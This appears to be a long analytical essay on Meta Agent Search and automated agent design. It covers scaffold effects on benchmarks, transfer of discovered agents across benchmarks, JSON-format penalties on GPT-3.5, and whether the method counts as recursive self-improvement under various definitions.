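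Even so, it is risky to assume that one scaffold is best for every model. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 hand-designed procedures for searching over programs on every combination of four models and three mathematical problems. These procedures decide which earlier programs a model should build on, so they are closer to Meta Agent Search itself than to the agents it discovers. Across more than 3.1 million model outputs, no procedure was reliably better across the twelve combinations, and the more complex ones often did worse than simple ones. Early progress did predict the final result, so Gupta and colleagues recommend starting several procedures on a new problem and dropping the weak ones, which is similar to testing a shortlist of agents on a new model.

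### ARC in 2026

Hu and colleagues tested their agents on the original ARC benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, where scaffolds have little room left to improve scores. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has scored 98% on it, a result verified by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. We would learn almost nothing about scaffolds by repeating the 2024 experiments with a current model, because those experiments used only easy puzzles and a new scaffold could add at most a couple of points.

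Scaffolds strongly affect scores on the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, where a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with two scaffolds. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter also uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons.

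| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same model, Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol when the model's reasoning was retained and long conversations were condensed.

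The same approach therefore helped two successive OpenAI models, but it relies on the company's own features and would need rebuilding for another company's model. Some developers are instead trying to make their models less sensitive to the scaffold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes the model's steady performance across scaffolds to the variety of tools and formats in its training data. In Xia and colleagues' tests, a version of that model scored 2.4 points lower on DeepSWE with DeepSeek's own scaffold than with a minimal one, but 5.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

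Astra can also build part of a scaffold while it works. ARC Prize observed this in a separate setup where Astra could run code. It wrote tools for each game, including programs to read the board, plan moves and check its predictions. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added others to handle combat and the guards' patrols. In 2024, a meta agent had to write such a program before the executor model received the first question.

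## Whether discovered agents keep their advantage on other subjects

Hu and colleagues also ran three agents from the MGSM search, unchanged, on seven other benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 still answering the questions. On six of the seven, at least one of these agents scored higher than every hand-designed agent. The largest leads were 26 and 13 points, on two mathematics benchmarks that share their problems with MGSM. The lead was 6 points in reading, and there was no lead in graduate-level science. The hand-designed agents' scores on GSM8K are suspiciously low, since another study got a higher score from GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt than any agent reached here.

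### The test on seven benchmarks

Running an agent on new questions removes most of the luck that may have helped it during the search. Any advantage that depends on GPT-3.5 would remain, because the executor model stayed the same.

Four of the benchmarks are sets of math word problems in English: GSM8K, GSM-Hard, SVAMP and ASDiv. GSM-Hard uses the GSM8K problems with larger numbers, while SVAMP and ASDiv are separate collections of easier problems. The other three benchmarks are DROP, MMLU and GPQA.

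| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture | Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop | Interactive Multimodal Feedback Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (used in the search) | 39.0 ± 3.4 (LLM Debate) | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 50.2 ± 3.5 | 47.4 ± 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 43.6 ± 3.4 (LLM Debate) | 69.5 ± 3.2 | 64.5 ± 3.4 | 64.9 ± 3.3 |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0 ± 2.7 (Role Assignment) | 31.2 ± 3.2 | 30.1 ± 3.2 | 27.6 ± 3.2 |
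| SVAMP | 78.5 ± 2.8 (Self-Refine) | 81.5 ± 2.6 | 82.6 ± 2.6 | 80.6 ± 2.8 |
| ASDiv | 89.2 ± 2.2 (Self-Refine) | 91.8 ± 1.8 | 89.9 ± 2.1 | 89.8 ± 2.1 |
| DROP | 65.8 ± 0.9 (Role Assignment) | 70.4 ± 0.9 | 70.4 ± 0.9 | 71.9 ± 0.8 |
| MMLU | 65.9 ± 3.2 (self-consistency) | 62.4 ± 3.4 | 67.0 ± 3.2 | 64.8 ± 3.3 |
| GPQA | 31.6 ± 3.2 (Self-Refine) | 28.6 ± 3.1 | 28.7 ± 3.1 | 29.9 ± 3.2 |

All three agents beat every hand-designed agent on the four mathematics benchmarks and on DROP. Only one did so on MMLU, and all three scored below Self-Refine on GPQA.

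Taking the best score in each row favours the hand-designed agents, because there are seven of them and only three discovered ones. In practice, someone would probably pick the agent with the best MGSM score and use it everywhere. The Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture has the best MGSM score among the discovered agents, and LLM Debate has the best among the hand-designed ones. The discovered agent leads LLM Debate by 25.9 points on GSM8K, 13.8 on GSM-Hard, 5.5 on SVAMP, 2.9 on ASDiv and 9.8 on DROP. It trails by 3.2 on MMLU and 2.8 on GPQA, which is within the margin of error.

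The three agents come from a single search, and two of them have almost the same name, so their results don't count as three independent tests. Hu and colleagues don't print the agents' code. They also tested only agents discovered in mathematics, so it is unknown whether an agent from the DROP or GPQA search would do well on MGSM.

### How much of the gain survives outside mathematics

For DROP, MMLU and GPQA, Hu and colleagues had also run a search on the benchmark itself. If $H$ is the score of the best hand-designed agent, $T$ that of the best transferred agent and $S$ that of the agent from the benchmark's own search, the share of the gain that survives the move is

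$$R = \frac{T - H}{S - H}.$$

| Benchmark | Hand-designed ($H$) | Transferred ($T$) | Searched on the benchmark ($S$) | Share of the gain kept ($R$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 65.8 | 71.9 | 79.4 | 45% |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 30% |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 29.9 | 34.6 | None |

Only the DROP result is very informative about transfer. On MMLU and GPQA, even the dedicated searches gained less than their margin of error, so there was hardly any gain to keep. The failure on GPQA is therefore only weak evidence against transfer.

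The 45% on DROP is also a rough estimate. With the published intervals, its margin of error is about 7 percentage points, but those intervals look too narrow for 800 questions. With ordinary intervals, the share could be anywhere from about 17% to 73%.

Agents discovered on mathematics also helped with reading, which Hu and colleagues find surprising. One possible explanation is that DROP, the reading benchmark, is the most mathematical of the three, since its questions involve counting and calculating. An agent that checks its sums could help with both. DROP was also the only benchmark whose prompt included a worked example, following OpenAI's test code, so even an agent that had never run on DROP was given an example of the short answers that get high F1 scores.

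The best transferred agent beat OPRO, the prompt optimiser, by 2.8 points on DROP but trailed it on the other two benchmarks. Optimising a prompt for the new subject may therefore work about as well as transferring a whole program from mathematics. A new search on DROP costs about another $300 and produced an agent that scored 7.5 points higher than the transferred one.

### Three benchmarks from one set of problems

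MGSM is a translated subset of GSM8K. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), which introduced MGSM, reports that professional translators put the first 250 problems of the GSM8K test set into ten languages, keeping the answers as Arabic numerals. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) also treats MGSM as a subset of GSM8K.

GSM-Hard also comes from the GSM8K test set. Its problems take the same steps to solve but have harder arithmetic. *PAL* (2022) introduced a method in which a language model writes a program to solve a problem, and its researchers used those programs to make GSM-Hard. They might replace $23 with $15,687 in both a question and its program, then run the program to get the new answer. For 71% of the 1,319 problems, they reused a program that had already given the right answer. They sampled new programs for the rest and worked out the last 50 answers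 by hand.

The two largest gains therefore come from the same kind of problems that the search used. They are good evidence that the agents hadn't adapted to a particular sample of questions or particular languages, but we can infer much less from them about other subjects, or even other kinds of mathematics.

Direct overlap between the questions is a smaller concern. If Hu and colleagues drew their 128 validation questions at random from the ten translations, the expected number of different problems among them is

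$$250\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{128}{2500}\right)^{10}\right] \approx 102,$$

or about 8% of the GSM8K test set. The meta agent received only scores and a sample question, so it had no way to write the answers into an agent. Selection could still have favoured agents that happened to suit those 102 problems, but that can't explain a lead of 26 points.

The same calculation for the 800 MGSM test questions gives about 245 different problems. Nearly every validation problem would also appear in the test, usually in another language. The published MGSM confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well, because three or four translations of a problem are counted as separate problems.

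On SVAMP and ASDiv, which don't consist of GSM8K problems, the best leads are 4.1 and 2.6 points. Part of the reason is that the hand-designed agents already scored 78.5% and 89.2% there. To allow for this, we can ask what share of the best hand-designed agent's errors the transferred agent removed:

$$\frac{T - H}{100 - H}.$$

This comes to 24% on ASDiv, 19% on SVAMP, 18% on DROP and 16% on GSM-Hard. It was 24% on MGSM, the benchmark the agents were selected on, and about twice that, 46%, on GSM8K. Moving from MGSM to GSM8K raised the Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture's score by 16.1 points, presumably because GPT-3.5 is better in English, but it raised LLM Debate's by only 4.6, so something seems to have limited the hand-designed agents' improvement.

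### The low comparison scores

On GSM8K, chain-of-thought scored 34.9% and the best transferred agent scored 69.5%. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the same version of GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark and measured 76.0% when the model could reason and answer in ordinary text.

For the other benchmarks, LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores but not the test settings. The scores may come from OpenAI's public test code, *simple evals*, because the GPT-4o mini scores on the same site match those that OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) reports from that code. *Simple evals* mostly gives the model questions without worked examples and has it reason before it answers. The table shows these outside figures beside those of Hu and colleagues.

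| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought (Hu and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 in outside tests | Best agent from the MGSM search | Agent searched on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.9 | 76.0 | 69.5 | – |
| MGSM | 28.0 | 56.3 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| DROP | 64.2 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 79.4 |
| MMLU | 65.4 | 69.8 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| GPQA | 29.2 | 30.8 | 29.9 | 34.6 |

The outside figures show the agents from the MGSM search beating GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt only on DROP, by 1.7 points. Even in the original searches, only the agent for DROP has a large lead, although the unseeded search on MGSM also found an agent that scored 67.5%. Differences of a few points mean little, because the outside tests used other samples and prompts and OpenAI warns that scores are sensitive to prompting, but gaps of 41 points on GSM8K and 28 on MGSM need an explanation.

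The most likely cause is the required answer format. The framework that all the agents use requires the reply to every model call to be in JSON, a format that stores text in named fields. The prompt for GPT-3.5 includes instructions to reply "EXACTLY" in this format and not to miss any fields. For chain-of-thought, the fields are "thinking" and "answer".

Tam and colleagues found that such demands can do great harm to GPT-3.5's mathematics:

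| How GPT-3.5 had to reply | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76.0% |
| JSON, with no fields prescribed | 74.7% |
| JSON, with prescribed fields | 49.3% |
| JSON mode, a setting that forces valid JSON | 29.9% |

The order of the fields in a JSON reply seems to be a large part of the problem. Tam and colleagues give the example of Eliza, who earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for 5 hours of overtime. In ordinary text, GPT-3.5 worked out $400 and $60, then added them to get $460. If a JSON reply starts with the answer, the model has to produce 460 before writing any of the steps that lead to it. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to put the answer first in JSON mode. It did so in every reply on a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, where its accuracy was 1.8%, compared with 56.7% in ordinary text. Almost all of GPT-3.5's replies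 were readable, so broken JSON was not the cause.

Hu and colleagues' scores fit this pattern. Their 34.9% lies between the results for prescribed fields and for JSON mode. Chain-of-thought falls far behind the outside figures only on GSM8K and MGSM, where a solution takes several steps. Tam and colleagues found that strict formats did little harm, and sometimes helped, when the model had to choose from a fixed list, as it does on MMLU and GPQA. Chain-of-thought's scores of 77.8% on SVAMP and 88.9% on ASDiv also fit, since a model can often solve an easy problem without writing out its reasoning.

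A format problem of this kind could produce a large lead for the discovered agents. If one model call analyses the problem and a later call gives the answer, the later call has the analysis in its prompt and can use it even if its own reply starts with the answer. The Verified Multimodal Agent from the MGSM search works like this, and so does LLM Debate, the best hand-designed agent on both MGSM and GSM8K. Tam and colleagues also tried a deliberate version, in which the model first answers in ordinary text and then converts its answer to the required format. For most models, this scored about as well as answering in ordinary text.

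If this explanation is right, the search in mathematics mainly found ways around a handicap the framework had created. That would still be an achievement for an automatic method, and useful to anyone who needs JSON from GPT-3.5. But a programmer could have got the same benefit by letting the model answer in ordinary text.

Nobody has confirmed this explanation. Neither the paper nor the repository's front page explains the low scores, and the printed framework omits the code that sends the request, so it doesn't show whether JSON mode was on. Self-Refine seems to count against the explanation, because it also returns earlier reasoning to the model but scored only 38.9% on GSM8K. However, it stops as soon as its critic accepts an answer, so many questions may have had only one attempt.

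Strict scoring is another possible explanation. When Tam and colleagues accepted only answers in one exact phrase, GPT-3.5 scored 43.7% on GSM8K, compared with 75.5% when another model extracted the answers. A framework that puts the answer in its own field avoids some of this problem, but a scorer might still mark "348 pets" wrong when the correct answer is "348". The high scores on SVAMP and ASDiv make this explanation less likely, unless Hu and colleagues scored those benchmarks differently. They mention in their repository that adding a subject may require adjusting the formatting prompts, so the prompts may have differed between benchmarks.

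The low scores are at least reproducible. When El and colleagues repeated the MGSM search with the same models, their best starting agent scored 38.4%, almost the same as the original 39.0%. Asking GPT-3.5 the same 800 GSM8K questions in ordinary text and scoring the answers the same way would settle the cause at little expense. If it got about 75% right, the best transferred agent would have no advantage on that benchmark.

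The format penalty depends heavily on the model. Tam and colleagues measured a drop from 94.6% to 87.0% for GPT-4o-mini in JSON mode, much smaller than the drop for GPT-3.5. This may help explain why Meta Agent Search showed no gain in mathematics in the AFlow comparison, where GPT-4o-mini answered the questions.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that asking for JSON had little effect on three small open models, but forcing every word to fit the format lowered scores on 200 GSM8K problems by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. In *The Format Tax* (2026), which covers newer models, the effect of JSON ranges from a loss of more than 16 points to a gain of about 13. An agent whose advantage comes from avoiding a format penalty could therefore help a lot with one model and not at all with another.

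### "Superior performance", benchmark by benchmark

Hu and colleagues claim in their abstract that the discovered agents "maintain superior performance" when moved to other domains. To test this, the table below compares the discovered agents with the hand-designed agents in the same paper, with margins of error that combine the published intervals. It also lists the lead of the Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture alone, since someone choosing by MGSM score would have picked that agent.

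| Benchmark | Lead of the best transferred agent | Lead of the top MGSM agent | Claim of superior performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.9 ± 4.7 | 25.9 ± 4.7 | Supported, but the comparison scores are doubtful |
| GSM-Hard | 13.2 ± 4.2 | 13.2 ± 4.2 | Supported, perhaps with the same problem |
| SVAMP | 4.1 ± 3.8 | 3.0 ± 3.8 | Within the uncertainty |
| ASDiv | 2.6 ± 2.8 | 2.6 ± 2.8 | Within the uncertainty |
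| DROP | 6.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 1.3 | Supported |
| MMLU | 1.1 ± 4.5 | −3.5 ± 4.7 | Within the uncertainty |
| GPQA | −1.7 ± 4.5 | −3.0 ± 4.5 | Not supported |

The largest lead on SVAMP barely exceeds its margin, and only because we are picking the best of three agents on that test. On DROP, a more realistic margin would be about 4.6 points. The best agent's lead would still be clear, but the top MGSM agent's lead would be borderline.

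The paper's main text reports results for GSM8K, GSM-Hard, MMLU and DROP, and says that the agents consistently outperform the baselines. The appendix, which adds the GPQA results, says only that the agents "outperform or match" the baselines, which is a fair description of the results outside mathematics.

### Later tests on other tasks

Later studies have mostly moved automatically designed scaffolds between sets of similar tasks, and even then the results are mixed. When Xia and colleagues moved a Meta-Harness scaffold to new programming tasks, it lowered the score, while their own method raised it. The *HarnessCompass* scaffold gained less on tasks that were not used in its search than on tasks that were. The agents that Gideoni and colleagues tested lost more accuracy than a majority vote did from one year's AIME questions to the next.

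None of these studies repeats the test of moving discovered agents from mathematics to reading, and MGSM is no longer a good starting point for doing so. According to *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), recent models average above 90% on it, so mistakes in the test data strongly affect the few points that remain. A new test would need harder problems, searches that start in several subjects, and a comparison agent that can answer in ordinary text.

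## Whether designing better agents counts as recursive self-improvement

Meta Agent Search doesn't meet most definitions of recursive self-improvement, because its designer is no better in the last round than in the first. An agent that keeps its advantage on other models and subjects is useful, but it doesn't make the search that produced it recursive. A few looser definitions do cover Meta Agent Search, though some of them would also cover many ordinary search algorithms.

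### Good, Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber

The idea of recursive self-improvement is usually traced to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better and better systems and so set off an "intelligence explosion" (summarised in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). He also suggested that such a machine might be the last invention people need to make (mentioned in Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*).

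Meta Agent Search is a modest example of machines designing better machines. GPT-4o wrote agents that scored higher than human designs on several benchmarks. But an intelligence explosion would require the new agents to design better ones in turn, and none of the agents from the search designed other agents.

An ultraintelligent machine meets this extra condition automatically, because a machine that is better at everything is also better at designing machines. But an agent that is better at grade-school mathematics may be no better at design, so Good's idea becomes ambiguous when people apply it to narrow systems.

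Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an unambiguous definition in his writings on "seed AI" in the 2000s. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, he defined recursive self-improvement as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. Meta Agent Search raised performance on tasks, but it could have expanded its own capacity to improve only through the archive, because the rest of the designer stayed the same.

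Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a stricter, mathematical version of recursive self-improvement, is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code if it can first prove that the change is beneficial. Meta Agent Search never rewrites the meta agent, and it relies on test scores instead of proofs. Later systems have also replaced proofs with tests, but unlike Meta Agent Search, they do rewrite themselves.

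Meta Agent Search counts as recursive self-improvement under Roman Yampolskiy's three levels from 2015, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also describe. The lowest level is self-modification that need not improve anything, such as a computer virus rewriting itself to avoid detection. "Weak" recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed algorithmic framework and runs into diminishing returns. "Strong" recursive self-improvement raises the ability to improve. Neural architecture search, in which a fixed algorithm looks for better network designs, is an example of the weak form, and Hu and colleagues model their own problem on it. Meta Agent Search is therefore recursive in the weak sense, as is nearly every current system that improves itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang believe that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

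### Definitions from 2026

In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) decide the matter by asking "whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement is produced". They list Hu and colleagues' work, under the name ADAS, with FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and another system that evolves programs. They find that the outer rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes remain largely fixed in all four, so they call these systems direct precursors of recursive self-improvement, not complete instances of it. Their test also applies to the archive, since they consider a system that keeps updating its memory under a fixed rule to be doing ordinary learning.

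Zhou and colleagues word their definition just as strictly but apply it broadly. A system must modify itself, retain the changes, and use the updated version both for later tasks and for further self-modifications. They count memory as part of the system, so their examples include a program that organises and revises its own notes. They also let a separate "teacher" make the changes. Their examples of teachers include GEPA, in which an optimiser rewrites another agent's instructions. By these standards, a fixed meta agent with a growing archive might qualify as a teacher.

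Some researchers use the term even more loosely. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that those working on software agents now apply it to loops that improve an external artifact, such as a prompt or a scaffold, while the model stays frozen. Meta Agent Search fits this description. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* also uses the term this way, but calls a gain self-improvement only if a control shows what the gain is measured against.

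*The Last AI Built by Humans* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) arranges recursive self-improvement into five levels, from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process itself. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Duan, Liu and colleagues distinguish two claims about the highest level. Structural recursion means that later generations inherit and reuse changes to the mechanism of improvement. Effective recursion means that successors are demonstrably better under comparable budgets and independent assessment. A system that rewrites its designer every day is structurally recursive even if the new designers are no better. Meta Agent Search isn't structurally recursive, because no round changes the mechanism of improvement, so the question of effective recursion doesn't arise.

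### Four conditions for recursive self-design

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, define a related term, "recursive self-design", by four conditions:

1. There is a target AI system whose architecture, tools, workflow, prompts, memory or code someone can inspect and modify.
2. An AI-driven process proposes the changes, as opposed to random variation or human patches.
3. An external task or utility function evaluates the changes, and the feedback influences which descendants the process retains.
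4. Retained descendants can serve as the starting point for later rounds.

None of the conditions requires the designer to change, so a fixed meta agent may satisfy them all. The discovered agents are readable Python programs, which meets the first condition, and GPT-4o proposes them, which meets the second. The third is less clear because the archive keeps every agent whatever its score, although benchmark scores influence which agents the meta agent builds on and which one people finally use. The fourth is met if an archived agent that inspires a later one counts as its starting point.

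Li and colleagues discuss ADAS as adjacent evidence but don't score it on these conditions. They contrast it with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents must remain able to modify themselves. They do score ShinkaEvolve, the program-evolution system that Gideoni and colleagues compared with Meta Agent Search. ShinkaEvolve's programs also descend from earlier programs, but Li and colleagues rate it "not primary target" on the fourth condition because the engine that makes the improvements is not the main thing that evolves. By the same reasoning, Meta Agent Search would do poorly on that condition too.

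Their equations also point this way. In ordinary optimisation, a fixed procedure $\Omega$ improves a solution $x_t$ within a fixed design space $D$. In recursive self-design, the system $S_t$ that searches and acts changes from round to round:

$$x_{t+1} = \Omega(x_t; D) \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad S_{t+1} = \Psi(S_t, R_t, C_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the feedback and $C_t$ stands for constraints such as human oversight. In Meta Agent Search, $x_t$ is the archive, $\Omega$ is one round of the search, and $D$ is the set of functions that the framework can run. That is ordinary optimisation, even if the solutions happen to be AI agents. The four conditions are therefore broader than the distinction they are meant to express.

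### When improvement sustains itself

A process can be recursive and still fizzle out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold above which improvements build on one another. His model covers a whole research system, including its people and computers, and measures capability $x$ by how cheaply the system can complete a fixed set of tasks. Without delays, progress follows

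$$\dot{x} = r\, f(x)\, e^{\Phi(x)}.$$

Here $r$ is the baseline rate of research, $f(x)$ falls as further progress becomes harder, and $\Phi(x)$ is the boost that existing AI gives to research. Suppose a small extra improvement $\xi$ comes along. Differentiating the equation gives

$$\dot{\xi} = v\,(\chi a - \sigma)\,\xi,$$

where $v$ is the current speed of progress. The gain $a$ measures how much more productive research would become if nothing got in the way, $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and other bottlenecks, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which progress gets harder. The extra improvement grows if $\chi a$ is larger than $\sigma$, so Burtsev defines a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic:

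$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

In a made-up example, a 1% improvement makes research 1.5% more productive, half of that gain gets through, and the remaining problems become 1% harder. Then $\mathcal{R}$ = 0.5 × 1.5 / 1 = 0.75. The first 1% leads to another 0.75% in the next cycle, then 0.56%, shrinking toward zero. If 80% of the gain got through, $\mathcal{R}$ would be 1.2 and each improvement would be larger than the one before.

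The speed $v$ doesn't appear in $\mathcal{R}$, so fast progress isn't evidence of self-sustaining progress. Running Meta Agent Search on ten times as many computers would produce agents sooner but wouldn't strengthen the feedback.

Within one search, the discovered agents contribute nothing to $\chi a$, because none of them takes part in design. They could only improve later designs through the archive, and the Stanford experiment that hid new agents from the designer found no sign that the archive helped. On that evidence, $\mathcal{R}$ is close to zero.

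The table applies each definition to Meta Agent Search. The verdict in Niu and colleagues' row is the one they published, and the others follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Source | What the definition requires | Does Meta Agent Search qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Good, loose reading | A machine designs better machines | Yes |
| Good, full argument | The new machines design still better ones | No |
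| Yudkowsky | The system expands its capacity to improve | Not shown; only the archive could do this |
| Schmidhuber | A program rewrites its own code after proving that the change helps | No |
| Yampolskiy, weak form | Performance rises within a fixed framework | Yes |
| Yampolskiy, strong form | The ability to improve rises | Not shown |
| Niu and colleagues | A retained change alters how the next improvement comes about | No, a direct precursor |
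| Zhou and colleagues | The system modifies itself and uses the new version to make further changes | Possibly, if the archive and meta agent count as parts of one system |
| *Compile Once, Run Cheap* | A loop improves an external artifact, with a control for comparison | Yes |
| Duan and colleagues, structural | Later generations inherit changes to the mechanism of improvement | No |
| Duan and colleagues, effective | Successors are demonstrably better under comparable budgets | No |
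| Li and colleagues | The four conditions for recursive self-design | Arguably on the wording, doubtful by their scoring of ShinkaEvolve |
| Burtsev | Each improvement leads to a larger one, so $\mathcal{R} > 1$ | No |

### The argument against

The case against calling Meta Agent Search recursive has three premises:

1. In a recursive process, the gains of one round improve whatever produces the gains of the next.
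2. In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent produces the gains, and it is fixed.
3. The discovered agents, which do improve, answer questions and never design agents.

If all three are true, no gain ever reaches the designer, and the process isn't recursive. Each premise has a reasonable objection.

### Whether better products are enough

Someone who follows Good could reject the first premise and say that recursive self-improvement only requires a machine to produce better successors. Good's argument is about a machine that designs other systems, so on this reading the meta agent would not have to edit its own code.

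But the first premise doesn't require that. It would be satisfied if the meta agent designed a separate program that was better at designing, and that program took over. The premise does rule out a process without feedback, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe Good's intelligence explosion as a positive feedback loop. A better successor matters to Good because it can do the next round of design better.

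People can use the term more loosely, as much of the recent literature on software agents does, but it then no longer distinguishes two processes with very different prospects. Suppose a fixed designer writes agents whose true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that testing is perfect. The best of 25 agents will on average be 7.9 points above the designer's typical agent. To raise that lead to 13.0 points, the designer has to write about 1,000 agents, or 40 times as many for another 5 points.

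Suppose each batch of 25 agents improves the designer slightly, so that the typical agent it produces is half a point better in each new batch. After the same 1,000 agents, or forty batches, the typical agent is 19.5 points better than at the start, and the best agent in the last batch is about 27 points above the original average. In the long run, even this small, steady feedback beats a fixed designer by a wide margin. The first premise is partly a choice about how to use a word, but that choice is based on the difference that made people interested in recursive self-improvement.

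### Whether the archive changes the designer

The second premise depends on what counts as the designer. The meta agent $M$ is the same in every round, but the archive $A_t$ that it reads grows. If the designer is the pair $(M, A_t)$, it changes from round to round, and so do the agents it is likely to write.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026), a design proposal without experiments, can be cited for or against this objection. Yang defines a process as recursive if accepted changes alter the operator that makes improvements "or its effective search space", and so change the distribution of future candidates. Adding an agent to the archive does change that distribution, which supports the objection. But Yang also ranks memory well below "meta-improvement" in a hierarchy of changes, and says that recursion begins when the mechanism behind future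 improvements becomes a target for improvement.

The problem with counting the archive is that almost any search with a memory would then be recursive. Lu (2026) gives a clear example in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*. A program has to find the right combination of seven logic gates in a fixed arrangement. Each gate can be AND, OR or XOR, so there are $3^7$ = 2,187 combinations. After each wrong guess, a checker returns an input for which the guess gives the wrong output.

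A search that ignored these replies needed 1,094 guesses on average. A search that remembered them and skipped every combination they ruled out needed about 10. Its choices depended on its earlier results, but it followed the same rule of elimination throughout. Lu doesn't present it as recursive self-improvement and says that the experiment doesn't demonstrate learned improvers. If a growing memory were enough to count as recursive self-improvement, this search would qualify more clearly than Meta Agent Search, because its memory has been shown to help.

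*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a test in which researchers give an early and a late version of the improver the same starting point and the same budget, then compare the results. If the improver is $M$ and the starting point is the archive, the early and late versions are identical, so we know without running the test that their results will not differ on average.

If the archive is part of the improver, the two versions differ, but comparing them requires a different starting point, such as a new benchmark. One version of the meta agent could read only the hand-designed agents, while the other could also read the 30 agents from a finished search in mathematics. Both would then design agents for reading questions. If the version with the longer archive did better, the mathematics search would have produced knowledge about design that is useful beyond one benchmark.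 Hu and colleagues ran each search independently, so their results don't show whether the longer archive would help.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which is mainly about robots, distinguishes two ways an improver may use acquired knowledge: to produce better procedures or to revise itself. To test either, the paper proposes a "frozen-knowledge control", which withholds the acquired knowledge and leaves the improver unchanged. In the Stanford study, El and colleagues came close to this test for learning within one search. They hid the new agents from the meta agent, and the search did no worse.

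The archive objection shows that the meta agent's output changes, but recursion also requires it to improve. The objection would be stronger if a later experiment found that an archive helps. Even then, the logic gates example suggests that learning about the current problem is different from becoming a better designer.

### Whether a discovered agent could do the designing

The third premise describes what happened in the experiments, not a limit on what the agents can do. A discovered agent is a function that takes a question and returns an answer, and the question could be "write a better agent for this benchmark". Someone could pass the meta agent's prompt to a discovered agent and run the program it returned. The ARC agents would need little adaptation, because they already write Python programs and revise them after testing.

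This would close the loop, but there is little reason to expect it to produce a better designer, because the search selects agents for their scores on benchmark questions. An agent may solve word problems well because it checks arithmetic well, which wouldn't help it decide how to combine model calls. Skills from the mathematics search didn't clearly carry over even to multiple-choice science.

Niu and colleagues raise the same problem for agents that do modify themselves: the best current agent isn't necessarily the best at producing stronger descendants. They point to the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the quality of its descendants instead of its own score. Meta Agent Search has no equivalent measure. To measure this, it would have to let each candidate design other agents and then test those agents.

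That would be expensive. A search on one benchmark cost Hu and colleagues about $300, so trying 30 candidate designers once each would cost about $9,000. One search per designer would also reveal very little, because results vary so much between searches. In the Stanford runs with the full archive, the MGSM scores had a spread of 4.8 points. If that is the standard deviation between searches, detecting that one designer produces agents 3 points better than another's would take about

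$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96 \times 4.8}{3}\right)^2 \approx 20$$

searches for each of the two designers. At the original prices that comes to about $12,000 for a single comparison, and even then a true difference of 3 points would reach the usual standard of significance only about half the time.

The third premise therefore holds for the published experiments. A recursive version may still be possible, but someone would have to build it and select its agents for a different skill.

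### Where the boundary falls

Meta Agent Search resembles a car factory whose machines never change. Every year the factory's engineers design a new model, test it and pin the results to the office wall, which corresponds to the archive. They look at these results before designing the next model. The cars may get better for decades, but no car is ever used to build another. A factory that makes machine tools and installs the best ones on its own production line is different, because a better tool this year can help it make better tools next year.

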